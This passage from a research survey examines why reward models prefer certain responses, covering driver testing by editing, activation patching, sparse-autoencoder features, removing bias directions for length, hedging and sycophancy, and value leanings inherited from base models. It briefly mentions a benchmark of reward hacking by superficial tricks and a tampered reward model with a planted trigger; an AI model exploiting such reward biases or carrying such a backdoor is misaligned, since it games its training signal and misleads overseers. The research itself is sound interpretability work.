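To fix this, they propose fine-tuning the reward models on edited pairs. They took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and left the labels unchanged. Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature reduced the average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, with almost no effect on RewardBench scores. Only the improvements for vagueness (23 points) and jargon (17 points) were clearly larger than the margin of error. Disagreement rose by about 4 or 5 points for structure and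 sycophancy, though this could be chance. Because the new pairs always put the feature in the rejected response, they train the reward model to penalise it everywhere, which is a mistake for structure because people generally liked it.

### Proposing drivers and testing them

In all these studies, researchers chose the features in advance. *RewardExplainer* instead uses a language model, the explainer, to propose drivers for each pair, and tests them by editing the responses. The explainer first learns to imitate drivers that GPT-4o wrote for about 4,800 pairs. GPT-4o was told which response scored higher, but nobody had tested whether its explanations were right.

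The explainer then proposes several drivers for each of another 4,000 pairs. A second language model adds each driver to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A driver passes if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The explainer is trained on sets of drivers that passed, paired with equally large sets that didn't, using direct preference optimization, which makes it more likely to write drivers like those that passed.

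The evaluation used 300 new pairs, with three drivers for each. These are the results when FsfairX was the target reward model and the explainer was Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters:

| Measure | Explainer that only imitates GPT-4o | After training on test results |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the driver raises the score | 45.00% | 65.33% |
| Removing the driver lowers the score | 42.46% | 58.55% |
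| Both | 32.33% | 48.44% |
| Preference prediction accuracy | 73.56% | 91.56% |

*RewardExplainer* reports results for nine combinations of target and explainer, and the gain of 16 points on both tests is the largest. The same explainer improved by only 5 points when the target was another reward model, RM-Mistral.

*Preference prediction accuracy* is measured without editing the responses. A language model reads one driver and the two responses, without their scores, and picks the response that fits the driver better. The prediction is correct if that response has the higher score. But the explainer was shown which response had won, so it could produce correct predictions by naming any trait that only the winner had. If the winner began with "Certainly", the driver "opens with a confident word" would lead to a correct prediction even if the opening had no effect on the reward model's score.

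After training, at least 43 percent of the drivers (91.56 minus 48.44) pointed to the right response but failed at least one of the editing tests. A driver can therefore accurately describe the winning response without causing its score. Before training the difference was 41 points, so training improved both measures without bringing them closer together.

Passing both tests isn't very demanding either, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of the drivers that reached the tests would pass both. Before any editing, a language model checks that the driver is clearly present in the higher-scoring response and weaker or absent in the other. The percentages appear to be out of all 900 drivers, so drivers that fail this check probably count as failing the tests. Some of the improvement may come from describing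 the responses better rather than from finding more causes.

*RewardExplainer* doesn't use the double rewrite, but its two tests partly serve the same purpose. Adding a driver must raise the score, and removing it must lower the score. A language model that tidies up whatever it edits will tend to raise the score both times, which makes the first test easier to pass and the second harder.

One driver that passed both tests was step-by-step explanation, in a pair of wrong answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is −1. RM-Mistral gave 4.8 to a worked solution that arrived at 24 and 2.4 to a bare answer of 4. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the bare answer raised its score by 1.3. Removing the steps from the worked solution lowered its score by 3.6, which put it below the original bare answer.

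The same procedure can search for biases that nobody has listed in advance. *RewardExplainer* took 50 pairs, kept the drivers that passed both tests in cases where RM-Mistral had disagreed with people, and merged them into six candidate biases. These include padding, polished wording, assertive phrasing, and repeating the user's circumstances back to them. *RewardExplainer* credits Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) with a related method, in which language models repeatedly propose and test possible biases.

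To check whether the six biases were useful, *RewardExplainer* added them to rejected responses and fine-tuned RM-Mistral on the result, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. This raised the model's score on RewardHackBench, which measures how well reward models resist superficial tricks, from 70.2 to 78.7. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain came from more training data, and targeting the biases added about 2.5 points.

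### Why a driver can fail

A driver can fail a test because the explanation is wrong or because the rewrite is bad. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes. After two rewrites, the question was whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". The score of such a sentence is weak evidence of how sentiment affects scores. In *RewardExplainer*, two language models graded the rewrites out of 10. Both gave averages above 9, but one of them had written the rewrites.

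A bad rewrite can also make a driver pass the test. One answer to the question "Why can cattle fly?" claimed that cattle "have wings or the ability to fly" but aren't naturally capable of flight. The proposed driver was answering directly, so the edit put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The edit made the answer more direct, but also clearer and more accurate, and any of these changes could have raised the score.

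The effect of other drivers depends on the context. For example, refusing might raise the score by 2 points when a request is dangerous and lower it by 2 when the request is harmless. The average effect over equal numbers of dangerous and harmless requests would be zero, even though refusing changes the score in every case. A driver can also seem to have no effect because another feature has the same effect. If an answer has both headings and numbered steps, removing the headings may leave the score unchanged even though the reward model gives higher scores to visibly organised answers.

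A researcher can tell these cases apart by reading the rewrites, discarding the bad ones, and repeating the test separately for different kinds of prompt. If a driver still has no effect for any kind of prompt, and no other feature of the responses substitutes for it, the explanation is probably wrong.

Features that change a response's score can still leave part of the gap between two responses unexplained. In one example from *RewardExplainer*, a user asks which of a cheetah, an elephant and a rabbit are predators and which are prey. RM-Mistral scored one answer 3.68 points above the other. The explainer proposed three drivers: labels or bullet points, extra context for each category, and explanations of ambiguous cases. All three passed both tests. Adding them one at a time to the losing answer raised its score by 1.21, 0.74 and 0.30 points, or 2.25 in total. Even if these effects add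 up, they account for only 61 percent of the gap. The effects of removing them from the winning answer account for 76 percent. The losing answer also classed the elephant as prey, while the winner put it in neither category, and none of the three drivers directly describes that difference.

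## Can the drivers be found inside the network?

It is hard to edit one feature of a response without changing others. Inside the network, a researcher can change one quantity and hold the rest fixed, but these quantities are unlabeled numbers.

### Splitting the score into contributions

Reward models are usually transformers, networks whose layers all work on one running internal state. Each layer has an *attention* part, which brings in information from other words, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which processes the result. Both parts add their output to the running state, so the final state is a sum. The reward head is linear, which makes the score a sum too:

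r = w · e + (w · a₁ + w · m₁) + … + (w · a_L + w · m_L) + b

Here *e* is the starting state, a₁ and m₁ are what the attention part and the MLP of layer 1 add at the last word, and *L* is the number of layers. Each term is the *contribution* of one part of the network. Most of these networks rescale the final state before it reaches the head, so the split uses the scale factor for that response.

Take a network with two layers and an internal state of only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0. To keep the example short, each layer counts as one part:

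| | Adds for response A | Contribution | Adds for response B | Contribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | (0.5, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | (0.5, −1) | 2 | (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | (2, 0) | 4 | (1.5, 2.5) | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Layer 2 contributes 2.5 points of the 3.5-point gap, or 71 percent. The layers' contributions add up exactly to the gap, but they show only where the difference entered the state. Layer 2 works on the output of layer 1, so its contribution might have been different if layer 1 had produced something else.

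One can also apply the reward head to the state partway through the network. In the example, the gap is 0 at the start, 1 after layer 1 and 3.5 after layer 2. *reward-lens*, a single-author preprint from April 2026, uses this method to measure how deep in the network a preference forms, defined as the depth at which the gap first reaches half its final size. It examines two 32-layer reward models, ArmoRM and one from the Skywork series, on about 695 pairs from RewardBench.

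In the Skywork model this happened 90 to 93 percent of the way through, on average, whether the pairs tested helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. In ArmoRM it happened 64 to 78 percent of the way through and varied far more from pair to pair. *reward-lens* attributes this to ArmoRM's multiple objectives and its gate. Another possible explanation is that ArmoRM's final gaps are sometimes so small that chance fluctuations in earlier layers could reach half of them. In ArmoRM, the kinds of pair with smaller average gaps also reached the halfway point earlier.

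Earlier layers might already represent the preference in a form that the reward head can't use until later layers convert it, so even the Skywork result doesn't mean that the network computes the preference late.

The largest contributions also came from the end of the network. For each of helpfulness, safety and correctness, the Skywork model's last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 198 of the 200 pairs tested. For ArmoRM's last MLP, the figure was at least 192.

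### When a large contribution has little effect

Researchers use *activation patching* to find out whether a part of the network affects the score. They run the network on the preferred response and the rejected one, and store the output of every part. Then they run the preferred response again, but replace one part's output with its output from the rejected response, and let the later layers recompute. The change in the score is the causal effect of that replacement.

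This effect can differ from the part's contribution when a network has redundant pathways. Suppose that part P adds 2 points to the score of a polite answer. Part Q, in a later layer, also responds to politeness, but adds its 2 points only if P's signal is missing from the state:

| | Contribution of P | Contribution of Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| P patched | 0 | 2 | 2 |
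| P and Q patched | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P has a contribution of 2, but patching it doesn't change the score, because Q takes over. Patching Q alone doesn't change the score either. Only patching both shows that the score depends on them. Conversely, an early part might supply the information about politeness that both P and Q use, while adding nothing along *w* itself. Its contribution would be zero, but patching it would remove the full 2 points.

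*reward-lens* tested whether contributions predict causal effects by patching all 64 parts of each model in turn. It then compared the ranking of the parts by size of contribution with their ranking by size of effect. The correlation between the two, which is 1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other, averaged −0.256 for the Skywork model and −0.027 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork pair, the last MLP contributed 5.6 points, more than any other part, but patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. Patching the first layer's MLP changed the score by about 30 points, although its contribution was unremarkable.

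These averages cover only three pairs per model, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, because *reward-lens* needed about half an hour per pair to patch every part. The individual correlations range from −0.445 to +0.125. The results show that contributions can be a bad guide to causes, but there are too few pairs to estimate how often this happens.

The 30-point effect is also hard to interpret. The average gap between the two responses in the helpfulness pairs was only 6.4 points, so patching did much more than make the preferred response resemble the rejected one. The first layer mostly deals with which word is in which position, and the two responses have different words in most positions, so mixing them probably gave the later layers something like scrambled text. The effect may therefore show only that a reward model needs to know what the words are, which doesn't explain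 any particular approval. Patching would reveal more about a driver if the two responses were counterfactual rewrites that differed in little besides that driver.

Both methods also produce locations, such as "the MLP in layer 32", and not features that someone could recognise in a response.

### Features in tuned chatbots

Sparse autoencoders produce features that people may be able to name. SARM has one built in, and researchers can also train one on the internal states of a finished model.

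In an early study, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues looked for traces of learned preferences in language models trained with rewards, rather than in a reward model. They trained small language models to produce positive text. The reward came from a dictionary in which people had rated words from −4 to +4, so they knew the true reward for every word. They then trained a *probe*, a simple model that predicts something from internal states, to estimate the reward from sparse features.

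The probes gave the right sign for 76 to 92 percent of the words but were poor at estimating how positive or negative a word was. The best rank correlation with the dictionary was 0.093. One model's probe gave "precious" a value of −0.81, although people had rated it +2.7. Either the language models hadn't learned the finer differences between words or the probes couldn't find them.

Marks and colleagues also trained language models on preference pairs about helpfulness or toxicity, and the probes distinguished positive from negative examples in these models at least 99.8 percent of the time. But the examples differed in how toxic, dangerous or biased they were, and a language model may well represent those differences without having learned which examples to prefer. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explain how the features produce the feedback signal.

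### Named features without a causal test

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 preference pairs, mainly about safety. They then trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on internal states from three quarters of the way through each network.

To find the features that matter for safety, they compared how active each one was on chosen and rejected responses:

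s = (activity on chosen − activity on rejected) / (activity on chosen + activity on rejected + C)

The constant *C* keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o read texts that activated the features with the largest positive or negative values and rate their relevance to safety from 1 to 5. They kept 32 features with a rating of 5. To check the ratings, they had people rate 500 random features too. The human ratings matched GPT-4o's for more than 80 percent of these features and never differed by more than 2 points.

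The top feature, number 1472, has a value of 0.59, so it was at least about four times as active on chosen responses as on rejected ones. According to GPT-4o, it represents content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. It would be strange for such a feature to be more active on chosen responses, because the reward model was trained on safety data. The feature may instead respond to answers that discuss such material in order to object to it. People and GPT-4o could agree that the feature is highly relevant to safety even if neither has described it correctly.

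Shi and colleagues used the features to pick out training pairs, rather than turning the features off and recomputing the score. They gave each pair a safety score based on how much more the chosen response activated the features linked to safe behaviour than the rejected response did. Removing the 4 percent of pairs with the lowest safety scores and retraining raised accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench from 92.3 to 94.2 percent for the smaller model, and from 94.9 to 96.5 percent for the larger one. Removing random pairs made little difference. Corrupting the labels of a small share of the highest-scoring pairs lowered accuracy on safety but barely changed accuracy on ordinary chat.

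So the features help locate the training pairs from which a reward model learns about safety, which is a step towards an explanation by origin. But this doesn't show that the reward model uses those features to produce its scores. A language model asked to read the pairs and pick out those about safety might have found much the same ones, and Shi and colleagues didn't compare their method with this approach.

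### Causal features without names

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) does intervene on features, to try to explain why small changes in wording can reverse a preference. It starts with pairs of replies that a reward model ranks correctly, then edits the text in ways meant to preserve its meaning until the ranking reverses. Some edits replace words with synonyms, and others add a sentence that praises or warns about the answer. In one example, a reply suggests deep breathing instead of alcohol for handling stress. When that reply is paraphrased with the same advice, the reward model gives a higher score to the other reply, which expresses pleasure that the user enjoys drinking.

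The study trains a sparse autoencoder on each of four reward models, including two recent Skywork models and one that other researchers had tampered with. A small classifier uses the differences between the two responses in a pair to predict whether the pair is original or altered. For paraphrases of HH-RLHF pairs, it was right 92 to 95 percent of the time using sparse features, but only 51 to 56 percent using the raw internal states.

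The autoencoder calculates its features from those same states, so the states already contained the information and the features only made it easier to find. The classifier may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's writing, since GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases but not the originals.

The more informative test is to find the features that become unusually active in altered responses, turn them off or reverse them, and recompute the score. For the paraphrases of HH-RLHF pairs, this restored the correct ranking in about 25 to 44 percent of cases. But it also reversed 8 to 23 percent of the rankings of unaltered pairs, and one model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 83 to 60 percent. Some of these errors may occur because the test replaces the model's internal state with the autoencoder's imperfect copy. Even so, the features clearly affect the score, and they probably help the model rank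 ordinary pairs too.

A second method leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a learned correction, calculated from all the features, to its score. When responses had been altered by adding a sentence, this restored 81 to 100 percent of the rankings on HH-RLHF. But the correction can work as long as the features contain information about what went wrong, even if the reward model didn't use that information.

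*Preference Instability in Reward Models* attributes unstable preferences to features that predict well in training but break easily when the wording changes. Its conference abstract more accurately calls this a hypothesis. In the tampered model, a planted trigger worked through a small set of features, and turning them off restored about 95 percent of rankings. But most of the effect of paraphrasing remains unexplained.

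The study also doesn't describe its features in words, so they aren't yet drivers that someone could identify in a new response. Shi and colleagues name their features but have no direct evidence that the features affect the score. A causal reduction needs both descriptions of the features and evidence of their effect. Another autoencoder might also have divided the same states into different features.

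### Starting from a named direction

A researcher can start from a named feature and look for its direction in the internal state, instead of finding features first and naming them afterward. *reward-lens* did this for six features: agreement, verbosity, helpfulness, formality, confidence and hedging. It then added different amounts of each direction to the internal state and recomputed the score.

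In the Skywork model, the score rose along a nearly straight line for all six directions. Confidence and hedging are opposites, yet both raised the score, so the six directions probably share something more general, such as being part of a fully written answer. The slope of each line was about 2.9 times the direction's alignment with the reward head. Adding directions of equal length just before a linear head necessarily produces a straight line and a fixed ratio like this. So we probably learn little from the experiment beyond how well each direction lines up with *w*.

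*One Bias After Another*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, takes directions away instead of adding them. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Three come from the Skywork V2 series, one comes from the research institute AllenAI, and the fifth is an older model built on a language model called DeBERTa. For each bias, they take the difference between the average internal states for examples with and without the feature, scaled to length 1, as the direction *p*. They then remove whatever part of a response's internal state lies along it:

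h′ = h − (p · h) p

With a linear reward head, the new score is

r′ = r − (p · h)(w · p)

so the change depends on how much of the direction the response has and how strongly the reward head rewards it. In the earlier toy network, suppose the direction for length is p = (0.6, 0.8). Then w · p is 0.4, which means that the network adds 0.4 points for each unit of length. Response A has 1.2 units and response B has 2.9. Removing the direction lowers A's score from 4 to 3.52 and B's from 0.5 to −0.66. The gap widens from 3.5 to 4.18 because B loses a larger bonus.

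For a linear head, removing the direction from *w* instead of from the internal state would give the same result. The method therefore tests whether the last step of the computation rewards a feature, but doesn't show how earlier layers detect it.

### Length, in both directions

To separate length from quality, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem they had a concise correct answer and an incorrect one, which averaged 171 and 184 words. They also had a language model pad the correct answer to an average of 477 words. If length doesn't matter, a reward model should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often in both versions:

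| Reward model | Chooses concise correct answer | Chooses padded correct answer | Chooses padded correct answer after removing the length direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork 0.6B (Qwen) | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork 8B (Qwen) | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork 8B (Llama) | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI 8B (Llama) | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The DeBERTa model has the familiar bias towards longer answers. It chose the correct answer about half the time when the two answers had similar lengths, but 84 percent of the time when the correct one was much longer. Removing the length direction lowered the 84 percent to about 50, so length explains almost everything that looked like mathematical judgement here.

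The four newer models have the opposite bias. Padding the correct answer made them 7.5 to 25 points less likely to choose it. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. Removing the length direction closed most of the gap for three of these models but had no statistically significant effect on the Skywork model based on Llama.

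Newer reward models don't always penalize length. Their scores still rise with length on the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, and the Skywork-trained models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested mildly preferred longer rewrites. The extra words there may have added something useful, whereas the padding in the mathematics answers didn't. If so, word count isn't the driver in these models. They may respond to something like how much information an answer gives for its length, and the direction that Fein and colleagues call length may partly represent padding.

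### Hedging and position

To test for a bias against uncertainty, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers from four question-answering benchmarks. When the correct answer began with this phrase, the reward models' accuracy in choosing it over a directly stated wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. After the researchers removed the direction for hedging, the drop was less than 2 points for every model.

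On one benchmark of general knowledge, the Skywork model based on Llama originally scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version almost every time, whether or not it could pick out the correct answer. Without the hedging direction, it scored the direct version higher on 65 percent of the questions it got right and 34 percent of those it got wrong. So its approval of direct answers has at least two drivers. One is a general penalty for hedging. The other, which the penalty had masked, is a more sensible tendency to favour directness when the model ranks the answers correctly.

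The direction also works outside the examples that Fein and colleagues used to find it. GPT-5.1 rated responses from 257 cases in RewardBench 2 where removing the direction changed which response was preferred. It rated the newly preferred responses as expressing more uncertainty than the previously preferred ones, averaging 3.29 out of 10 against 2.40.

But removing a direction can also remove useful information. In a related experiment, each answer ended with a statement of low, medium or high confidence. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model favoured and whether the model chose the correct answer. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Skywork model based on Qwen, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the one based on Llama. The directions in the Llama-based model evidently encoded more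 than a preference for confident statements.

The last bias they classify as removable is a preference for answers in certain positions, though removal worked much better in some models than in others. They moved the correct answer among options A to D and measured how much accuracy varied. On the mathematics questions, removing the position directions cut the standard deviation across positions from 28 points to 4 for the DeBERTa model, but barely changed it for the Skywork model based on Llama, from 7.6 points to 7.7.

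None of these removals lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by much. The five models averaged 70.1 percent before and 69.3 to 70.1 percent afterwards.

### Biases that resist removal

Fein and colleagues classify two biases separately, as high-complexity. One is sycophancy, which they tested by having the user suggest an answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models endorsed it in 24 to 63 percent of the cases where they would otherwise have chosen correctly. Removing the direction for agreement with the user reduced this error for most models and benchmarks, but it also made the models less likely to accept a correct suggestion when they would otherwise have been wrong.

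Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is too entangled with useful signals for a linear correction. That is a good reason not to use this correction, but it doesn't make the driver complicated. Suppose a reward model simply adds 3 points to the answer it would otherwise choose and 4 points to whatever the user suggests. It will accept every suggestion, right or wrong. Without the 4 points, it will reject wrong suggestions on questions it can answer, but also right suggestions on questions it can't. Its acceptance rates for right and wrong suggestions will both fall, as they mostly did in the experiment. Reducing only the harmful agreement would require identifying the wrong suggestions, which the model can't do reliably.

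This toy model doesn't fit all the results. It predicts that harmful agreement should disappear, but much of it remained. Averaged equally across the four benchmarks, the AllenAI model's acceptance of helpful suggestions fell from 82 to 28 percent, while its acceptance of harmful ones fell only from 52 to 50 percent. Something besides this one direction, such as other directions or a combination of features, must be sustaining the harmful agreement.

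The other resistant bias is a preference for the writing styles of particular language models. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured the probability it assigned to each of 4,800 responses, relative to a panel of other models, and correlated this with the responses' scores. The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1 in size, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

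Resemblance to Qwen2.5-7B's text predicts the reward models' scores, but it may not cause them. Text that resembles Qwen2.5-7B's may also be better organised or more complete, and the reward models could be responding to that. The case for calling this bias resistant is also weaker than the case for sycophancy, because Fein and colleagues don't report the scores after removing a style direction. They report only how well a linear classifier could detect style from the internal states. Its AUC was 0.66 to 0.85 at first and 0.53 to 0.62 after they removed one direction. For length, which they count as removable, the AUC was still 0.51 to 0.77 after the same treatment.

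A bias can also be hard to remove because its driver depends on two features together. For example, if a reward model rewards refusing dangerous requests but penalises refusing harmless ones, the direction for refusal may have no overall connection with the score, and removing it will change nothing. "Refuses when the request is dangerous" is still simple enough to count as a driver, although no single direction for refusal would reveal it.

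A researcher can find such a driver by testing the two kinds of request separately. They can test sycophancy in a similar way, using right and wrong suggestions on questions that the reward model can or can't answer by itself. If the scores for new pairs followed the pattern, the approval would have a simple explanation, even though removing one direction had failed to reveal it.

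## What do reward models inherit from their base models?

A reward model can approve of something that its preference pairs give it no reason to approve of. It may have inherited that tendency from its base model. Finding the direction inside the network that produces the approval would show how the approval works, but not where it came from. Comparing reward models that share training data but have different base models can test whether the tendency was inherited.

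### Scoring every possible answer

That comparison requires a way to find out what a reward model approves of without choosing the responses in advance. *Exhaustive token search* does this for very short answers. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of *tokens*, which include words, pieces of words, emoji and fragments of computer code. Google's Gemma models have about 256,000 tokens and Meta's Llama 3 models about 128,000. A researcher picks a question that calls for a one-word answer, has the reward model score every token as a response, and sorts the tokens by score. The sorted list shows which one-token answers the reward model scores highest and lowest. Even two-token answers are impractical to search this way, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion of them.

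Christian and colleagues introduced the method in a 2025 study in which ten reward models scored answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Two of the models came from the same developer, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, with "wonder" and "hope" close behind. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring answers were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model's were mostly broken pieces of code.

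The 2025 study couldn't determine how much of this was due to the base model. By itself, sharing a base model accounted for about 27 percent of the variation in how similar two reward models' rankings were. When the regression also included each model's position on the RewardBench leaderboard, that effect shrank to almost nothing and was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard, although a stepwise version of the regression kept it as a small factor. The study also found that common words tend to score higher, which could also be inherited from the base model.

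### Freedom and love

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) is a more systematic follow-up that tested the same ten reward models with 54 prompts. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with slight variations in wording, such as "in the world" instead of "of all time".

They also replaced their impressions of the top words with word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers the "Big Two" dimensions of *agency*, which concerns a person's own goals ("success", "skills"), and *communion*, which concerns relationships ("friends", "love"). The other covers the five concerns of moral foundations theory. For each reward model and prompt, they took the median rank of the words in each category:

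| Words | Which reward models rank them higher as the best thing | Which rank them higher as the worst thing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama-based | Gemma-based |
| Communion | Gemma-based | Llama-based |
| Care | Gemma-based | Llama-based |
| Fairness | Llama-based | No clear difference |
| Authority | Llama-based | Llama-based |
| Loyalty | Gemma-based | Gemma-based |
| Sanctity | Gemma-based | Gemma-based |

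The second set of prompts matters because a reward model might add a bonus to certain words, whatever the question. In that case, the same models would rank those words higher on both sets of prompts. For agency, communion and care, the order reverses, so the scores depend on what the words mean as answers. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the order doesn't reverse, and a fixed bonus would explain the result just as well. This is a good reason to concentrate on agency and communion, as Christian and colleagues do in the rest of their study.

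The differences for agency and communion have effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43, so the averages are about four tenths of a standard deviation apart. If the ranks in the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, a random result from the favoured group would rank above a random result from the other about 61 percent of the time. The difference is noticeable, but the two groups overlap a lot.

The preference is also relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. They averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

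The ten existing reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, differ in more than their base models. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. The models' developers also used different data and methods. Any of these could produce a difference between the two groups.

### The same leaning in the word probabilities

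If the difference comes from the base models, it should be visible in them before anyone adds a reward head. A reward model's base model is often a chatbot tuned from a *pretrained* model, which has only learned to continue text, so Christian and colleagues checked both the chatbots and the pretrained models. They took 82 agency and communion nouns that are in both vocabularies and measured how likely each model was to give each noun as the answer to the same 54 prompts.

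The tuned version of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) ranked agency words higher as the best thing than the tuned version of Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) did, and Gemma ranked communion words higher. The order reversed for the worst thing. The pretrained versions showed the same pattern, so the difference existed before the models were tuned into chatbots and before the reward modelling.

They also compared the models without any word list, using a formula from the mathematics of RLHF. Maximising the average score minus β times the distance from the starting model has an exact solution. The new probability of each response is its old probability multiplied by e^(score/β), and then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

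score = β × log(new probability / old probability) + c

where *c* depends only on the prompt and so cancels when one compares two answers to it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this formula to train a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model, as Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) explain in *Value Drifts*.

The formula applies even if the new model wasn't made from the old one. For example, we can treat Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one, and calculate an *implicit reward* for every token, which is the score an imaginary reward model would have to give that token to turn Gemma into Llama.

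In practice, very rare tokens spoil the calculation. Here is an example with invented probabilities and β = 1:

| Token | Probability in Gemma | Probability in Llama | Log-ratio | Weighted log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.48 |
| Love | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| A code fragment | 0.000000000001 | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.000007 |

The code fragment has by far the highest log-ratio, because it is a million times more probable in Llama, but neither model would ever give it as an answer. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply each log-ratio by the token's average probability in the two models:

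weighted log-ratio = ½ (p + q) × log(q / p)

where *p* is the probability in Gemma and *q* the probability in Llama. A token now gets a large value only if at least one of the models is reasonably likely to say it. To test the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", then compared it with the original. All ten words came out on top, although a few of the other measures they tried also managed this.

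With the real models and the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest value among about 85,500 shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, across model sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

An implicit reward can be computed for any two language models, so its existence isn't evidence of how either was made. The tokens that ended up at the extremes are informative because nobody had picked them beforehand. The gap between the two words also tended to grow with model size. Some of that growth may only reflect larger models concentrating more probability on a single answer, which also raises the weighted value.

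### Same comparisons, different starting points

To isolate the base model's effect, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models. They started from the two small tuned models and gave both the same preference pairs, identical settings and the same order of magnitude of training. They trained one pair of reward models on about 77,000 Skywork comparisons and others on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, Unified Feedback. After every 1,000 training steps, they saved a copy of each model and repeated the token search on it.

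In the Skywork runs, the gap was widest at the first saved copy, narrowed over the next few thousand steps, and then stayed roughly constant for the rest of the 9,578. For the words whose scores changed most, training on the comparisons moved the two models closer together. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision".

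More data helped, and its source made little difference. Reducing the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. But 100,000 pairs weren't enough when the researchers repeated the experiment with a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. The Qwen-based reward model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the others didn't close. If anything, the gap seemed to widen during the Skywork training.

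Christian and colleagues also found a large gap in Gemma- and Llama-based reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. However, the training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may preserve the base model's leanings too, so these models are weak evidence about what the same amount of ordinary training would do.

The in-house models have a similar limitation. To save computation, the researchers trained them with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Adjusting the whole network might erase more of the base model's leaning. The models were also small, at 2 or 3 billion parameters. The experiments measured only two dimensions of value, agency and communion, so a reward model could lose its leaning on those and keep others.

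The largest uncertainty is whether the inherited leaning matters for ordinary responses. The 2025 study found similar patterns in answers of several tokens, using an automatic search for high-scoring sequences, but these are still far from real replies. Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near their parents. One could write two equally good replies, one recommending each option, and see whether Llama-based reward models give the job reply the higher score more often than Gemma-based ones with the same training. If they didn't, the leaning would be real but mostly harmless, because the rest of a full reply would outweigh it.

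### Why the comparisons don't erase it

This gap remains after tens of thousands of comparisons, probably because few of them are relevant to it. Bradley-Terry training changes scores only in ways that help predict the choices in its preference pairs. If the two responses in nearly every pair express the same attitude to freedom and love, the pairs provide little signal for changing how the network ranks freedom and love.

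Bhatia and colleagues found a similar pattern in chatbots. They measured the stances that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models expressed on subjects such as immigration and abortion throughout training. Fine-tuning on example conversations quickly set those stances. For one small Llama model and one dataset, it raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. Preference training afterwards usually changed much less. One version, which used a reward model, raised the probability of a supportive answer about immigration by 0.11. The chosen and rejected responses in standard preference data expressed almost the same stances. But when the researchers built pairs that differed in values, preference training could change the chatbot's stances.

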